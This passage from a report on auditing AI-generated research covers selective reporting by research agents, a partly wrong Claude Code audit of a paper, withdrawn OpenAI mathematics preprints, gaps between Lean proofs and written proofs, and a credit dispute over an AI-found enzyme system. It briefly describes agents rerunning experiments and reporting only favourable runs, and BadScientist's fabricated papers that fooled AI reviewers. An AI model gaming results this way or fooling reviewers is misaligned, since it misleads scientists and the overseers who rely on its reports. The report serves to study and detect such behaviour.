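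They also point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the one that gets in. By contrast, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* discloses that three of its four research ideas failed and the fourth led to a publication at the Agents4Science conference in 2025.

### A code audit that was partly wrong

Agents4Science also shows how an outside check of the code can help and how it can fail. Claude Code wrote its *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284. The submission described BadScientist, a system that writes fabricated papers to test whether AI reviewers accept them. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that some reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers and that some gave a passing score to papers whose integrity they had just questioned.

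The audit rated the submission as high risk and listed seven red flags. It was right about the most important one, that the results folder contained only a note pointing to an anonymous website, so nobody could check the paper's figures from the submitted files. The audit also found no code for calculating the reported acceptance rates and no data for checking the AI reviewers against human decisions. A reviewer with only the paper could not have discovered these gaps.

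Another flag, marked as critical, was false. Claude Code stated that the models "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1" did not exist, and suggested that the experiments might have run on private infrastructure. OpenAI had released all four by August 2025, two months before the audit of 14 October 2025. The audit describes OpenAI's models "as of January 2025", so Claude Code probably relied on its training data and did not look the names up.

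The other three flags covered things the audit itself called expected, such as blank passwords in the submitted code and invented data in a system built to produce it. That leaves three useful warnings out of seven. The audit was also careful about its main finding. It judged that the missing results probably did come from this code, and recommended asking for them before making a decision.

The false positive was easy to catch because the audit gave the file and line behind each finding, and anyone could compare the model names with OpenAI's public list. An organiser who read only the rating would have had no reason to check them. An AI auditor needs access to current information, and a person should confirm any finding that would lead to a paper's rejection.

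### What an auditor must be given

To rule out post-hoc selection, an auditor needs records of what the system tried as well as what it reported:

- A plan dated before the first run, naming the dataset, the metric, the baseline and the number of runs. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes an audit protocol for research agents in which they register the choices for a confirming experiment in advance. The agent can still explore freely before that.
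- A list of every run, including crashes and abandoned attempts, taken from the computer that ran them. The bill for computing time is a useful cross-check. If a paper reports five runs of 50 GPU-hours each and the project used 3,000 hours, the auditor should ask what happened in the other 2,750.
- Every metric for every run, which shows whether a different choice would have reversed the conclusion.
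- The data files and the code that loads them. These expose small samples and generated data, even when the score looks ordinary.
- The information that the system had when it chose what to report. If this included test scores, the result needs a new test.
- The agent's transcripts and all the reviews it received. Fable 5's reason for its reruns was in its transcript, but an agent may not write its reasons down, so a clean transcript proves little.

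To detect choices made after seeing the results, a record must cover more than the reported numbers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which 936 agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Such a ledger guards against invented and misattributed numbers, but it does not cover runs that no paper reported.

Conferences could also reduce the incentive to select favorable results. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that conferences accept some studies based on their question and plan, before anyone knows the results. An agent would then gain nothing from a lucky run, although someone would still have to check that it had followed the plan.

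An auditor who finds that a result was the best of many should rerun the winning method with new seeds, preferably on new data, and run the baseline equally often. Readers without access to the system can at least ask the developers how many runs it made. Until they know, the reported score could be the best of any number of attempts.

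## Checking a claimed proof or discovery

A written proof is easier to audit than an experiment in one respect, because everything that supports it should be on the page. An outsider needs expertise and time, but no logs, seeds or list of abandoned runs. They must check whether the argument is right, whether it proves the statement in the announcement, and whether the result is new. A proof can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, most of the technically correct answers from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia did not address the problem Erdős had meant.

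### Three withdrawn manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. Less than 24 hours later it withdrew three, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction.

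Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) identifies the first manuscript as one on Weil classes, which mathematicians use as test cases for the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. Of the two papers that depended on it, one concerned the Hodge conjecture for a family of four-dimensional spaces and the other a related construction. A wrong sign can make two terms appear to cancel when they add up. Such an error breaks the proof even if every later step is correct, but it does not show that the theorem is false.

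After the withdrawals, 300 of the 719 remaining main results (42%) had a proof in Lean. Actu Alt Plus reports that the other 419 relied on human reading alone. The three withdrawn papers very probably had no formal proofs of their main results either, because Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. If Lean had accepted a different proof of the same theorem, OpenAI could have rewritten the text and kept the result.

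OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts the same day, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and updating a citation, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site 金融界. A company spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair. In practice, this policy leaves readers to do part of the checking after the announcement. An association of professional mathematicians objected that nobody had asked for this work, and urged colleagues to stop working with the company.

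Of the 722 manuscripts, three (0.4%) were withdrawn and 17 (2.4%) were either withdrawn or revised. These percentages count only the faults that someone had found and OpenAI had acknowledged after one day, so they are not error rates. If, hypothetically, readers had found a tenth of the fatal errors by then, about 30 manuscripts would be wrong, or 4% of the release.

The errors were also correlated. A single mistake caused all three withdrawals, and ten of the 17 affected manuscripts belonged to two families of related results. Anyone relying on one of these papers should therefore check which other papers it depends on. The overall rate also combines results checked in Lean with results that were not. If none of the three withdrawn papers had a formal proof, they make up 0.7% of the manuscripts without one.

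### Outside reviews of the August results

OpenAI had released a smaller set of ten results on 1 August 2026, all with formal proofs. OpenAI estimated in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of model output. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

Checking the written proofs took much more human effort. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compared 18 outside assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main result. The 18 assessments did not come from 18 independent reviewers, and three of the ten chapters had only one assessment each. Sienicki and Sienicki also took part in the review project they summarised.

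A later paper can support a theorem even if its author never checks the original proof. One of the August results concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. OpenAI proved that the problem remains hard even if a program may return a point up to n^(1/400) times as far away as the nearest one, where n is the number of dimensions. A later paper by Song raised the factor to nearly n^(1/8). If the two papers use the same definitions and assumptions, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's.

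The improvement also shows that a correct and new theorem can leave most of the problem to later work. For n = 1,000, the first result's factor of n^(1/400) is only 1.017, while the improved factor of n^(1/8) is about 2.4.

One reviewer did report an apparent error, but it was the review that was wrong. OpenAI's chapter on quantum parallel repetition studies what happens when players play many rounds of a game at once. Part of the argument applies when the average chance of losing one of the remaining rounds is above a threshold δ, given that the players have won the rounds in a set D:

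average of P(not W_i | W_D) > δ

In the manuscript, W_i means winning round i, and a bar over W_i means not winning it. Sienicki and Sienicki's earlier audit used text extracted from the PDF by software that had dropped the bar. The formula then described the chance of winning, which made the argument look backwards. The auditors' objection was reasonable for the altered formula and could have supported a counterexample to it. They withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset page.

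Confidence in a written proof can also be misplaced. In an earlier exercise called First Proof, OpenAI thought one of its attempts was likely to be correct, but changed its assessment after criticism from experts and other readers.

### A correct theorem beside an unchecked paper

Before relying on a Lean proof, a reader should check that it adds no axioms of its own and contains no "sorry", the keyword that tells Lean to accept a step without proof. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the repository for the August results lists no "sorry" in any of the main proofs. Files that only state the problem may contain the word on purpose, so a simple search of the repository could raise a false alarm.

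A valid formal proof establishes the theorem but doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a short example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof with the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean.

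At x = 0 the wrong factorisation gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which makes the theorem obvious because a square can't be negative. The model used the correct factorisation in the Lean proof, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but the written proof is wrong. Someone who saw only that the Lean file compiled could have concluded that the written proof had been verified too.

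Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in one of OpenAI's most prominent results. In September 2026, the company announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce a flow that breaks down in finite time. The Lean code for the result proves the theorem, but parts of the code differ from the paper.

One mismatch concerns a periodic function F of two variables. The operator N takes the derivative of F in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ reverses this. The paper and the code both limit the size of N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives, but they need to know different amounts about F:

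- The paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F.
- The Lean code uses the first m + 5.

The paper's estimate is stronger because it assumes less. To see why four extra derivatives should be enough, write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most a constant times |k|^−(m+4). Reversing N can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m. The exponents add up to

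−(m + 4) + 1 + m = −3

In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite. The paper's estimate therefore looks right, but Lean has checked only the weaker one, so a mathematician who wants to reuse the version with four derivatives has to rely on the written argument.

The second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow. The code's bound contains a quantity that the paper's does not, and its proof is different. Bastounis and colleagues could not derive the paper's bound from the code's.

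They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. In its repository, OpenAI describes the code as a formalisation of "the results" in the paper, which can fairly mean the main theorems rather than every intermediate estimate. A reader who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the Lean theorem, if it states the right problem. The written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

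Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that this task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular paper. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the estimate for N⁻¹F with the code, the model found the missing derivative in under four minutes.

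The same distinction applies to the most serious reservation about the August results. One reviewer called for a major revision of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture because several steps in its analysis were too compressed to check. The theorem also has a formal proof, so the reservation is about whether people can follow and reuse the written argument. The reviewer offered no counterexample, and a second reviewer asked only for minor changes.

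### Matching the formal statement to the announced one

A formal theorem can also differ from the announced one, because a definition may leave out a condition or a familiar name may refer to something easier. A dispute in August 2026 over Connes's rigidity conjecture shows why readers have to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the announced theorem.

The conjecture is about groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. From any countable group G they can build a kind of algebra, L(G), called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups can have the same algebra. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* states the conjecture for groups that meet two conditions:

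- The group has infinite conjugacy classes (ICC). This means that it is infinite, and that for every element g except the identity, the expression hgh⁻¹ takes infinitely many values as h runs through the group.
- The group has Kazhdan's property (T), a form of rigidity. Roughly, if the group acts on a space without changing lengths and almost fixes some direction, it must fix some direction exactly.

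Connes conjectured that two such groups with the same algebra must be the same group. To refute this, OpenAI needed two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra. If its formal statement had left out any of these requirements, a well-known or trivial example would have satisfied it.

| Part missing from the statement | An easy example that would satisfy the rest |
|---|---|
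| Infinite conjugacy classes | The remainders 0 to 3 under addition, and pairs of the remainders 0 and 1. Both groups have four elements, and both algebras consist of lists of four complex numbers |
| Property (T) | The group of rearrangements that move only finitely many items of an infinite list, and the "lamplighter group". Their algebras are the same by a theorem that Connes proved in the 1970s |
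| The same algebra | Whole-number matrices with determinant 1, of size 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 |
| Different groups | Any suitable group, compared with itself |

Lean would accept a correct proof of any of these weaker statements, even in a file with the conjecture's name at the top. A reader who can't follow the full proof can still test the definitions by checking whether such easy examples satisfy them.

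The first row of the table also helps explain why OpenAI's counterexample works. The algebra does not record one difference between the two groups. In the group of remainders, 1 + 1 = 2, and it takes four 1s to get back to zero, while in the group of pairs, any element added to itself gives zero.

Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, describes how OpenAI used the same effect in infinite groups. Each group combines a commutative part D with a group H that acts on it. The algebra depends on D only through a space on which H acts, and two different choices of D can give equivalent spaces. In one choice, adding any element of D to itself gives zero, while the other has elements that give zero only when four copies are added. H has no elements of finite order except the identity, so every element of finite order in the combined group lies in D. One combined group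 therefore has an element of order four and the other has none, which proves that they are different groups.

In August, an outside critic objected that OpenAI's groups did not meet both conditions of the conjecture. This was the right thing to question, because if the objection had been correct, the result would have been a true theorem about groups the conjecture doesn't cover, not a counterexample.

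But the objection was wrong. Zhou, who was working on the same problem, describes OpenAI's groups as an infinite family that has both properties. The one outside assessment of that chapter in Sienicki and Sienicki's collection found the construction sound, and its requested changes were mainly to notation and exposition. MathWorld now lists the conjecture as disproved. Outside auditors were mistaken both here and in the complaint about the missing bar, so an auditor's claim of an error needs checking too.

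The conjecture would be false even if the objection had been right, because Zhou constructed a different pair of groups that refutes it. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives another pair. But Zhou's paper does not reproduce OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family, so that claim still depends on OpenAI's own proof.

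Zhou explains that mathematicians had come to regard Connes's original rigidity conjecture as too broad. The counterexamples do not settle a narrower version, which covers only certain groups that come from geometry, called higher-rank lattices. An announcement that AI has disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture is accurate, but readers could easily think it covers the narrower version too.

In one of the October results, the gap between the formal statement and the full claim is smaller. For ordinary square matrices, if ab = 1 then ba = 1. Irving Kaplansky conjectured the same rule for group rings, which consist of sums of group elements with numerical coefficients. OpenAI's model found a group for which the rule fails. A published theorem implies that such a group is also non-sofic, meaning that finite permutations can't approximate it well.

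*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the October release, points out that the Lean statement does not include this second conclusion. The published theorem easily fills the gap, but the second conclusion was not itself computer-checked. Only one of the release's two companion papers had a formal proof. Readers therefore need to find the formal theorem for each claim rather than rely on a "Lean" label for the whole project.

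### Deciding whether a result is new

A correct proof can repeat earlier work, and an automated literature search is weak evidence that it doesn't. The AI Scientist, for example, labelled a standard technique novel. Formal checking doesn't help, because Lean checks only whether a proof is valid.

Complaints about credit followed within days of the August release. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that a key argument about sphere packing had already appeared in 2016. If the manuscript failed to credit it, OpenAI overstated how much of the work was new, but the theorem would still be true. Whether such an omission counts as misconduct depends on the conduct of the people who released the paper.

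A result can also be new while most of its method is old. Reviewers of another August chapter, on how hard it is to compute a matrix quantity called the permanent, thought the proof was very probably right. They noted that its general tools were already established, and that the new part was a construction that made those tools work for the permanent. *What the Machine Invented* similarly classifies the parts of the Kaplansky counterexample: the underlying system of points and lines is new, one step about finite groups is classical, and another property also appears in earlier work on error-correcting codes.

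To divide a proof like this, a specialist has to compare each step with the literature. A search for the title or the final theorem would have missed an older argument inside a new proof.

Two teams can also find a result at about the same time. Zhou had assembled a preliminary manuscript on the Connes conjecture by 27 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's announcement, using an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou describes the two projects as independent and says OpenAI's paper acknowledges this. The two sides agreed and their constructions visibly differed, so there was little to argue about.

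### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

A discovery in biology led to a harder dispute over credit. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

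The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. This reply addresses whether the Copenhagen work could have leaked into the search, but not Mestre's other point, because people can steer a search towards a promising group of enzymes without seeing anyone's transcripts.

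A third complaint was that nobody knew what the system did, which was still true in early October. This limits the importance of the finding, since resembling CRISPR does not show that the enzymes cut DNA or could edit genes. But a team can truthfully announce that it has found an unfamiliar system before anyone has worked out what the system does.

These questions need different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
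|---|---|
| Does the system exist? | The DNA sequences and the database entries that contain them |
| What does it do? | Laboratory experiments on the enzymes |
| Who found it first? | Dated files from both teams |
| Did the Copenhagen work influence the search? | The agents' inputs, and records of what data they and the staff could access |
| How much did people guide the agents? | The prompts, the full logs and any earlier searches |

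A search of published papers could not have found the Copenhagen team's work, because it was unpublished. Such a search can support the claim that a finding is new to the literature, but not that nobody else has made it. Dated files could show that the Copenhagen team was first, but they would not prove copying, because both teams were studying something that already exists in nature and could have found it independently.

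The dispute gives no reason to doubt that the enzyme system is real. If Mestre is right that the two findings are essentially the same, the Copenhagen work is evidence that the system exists.
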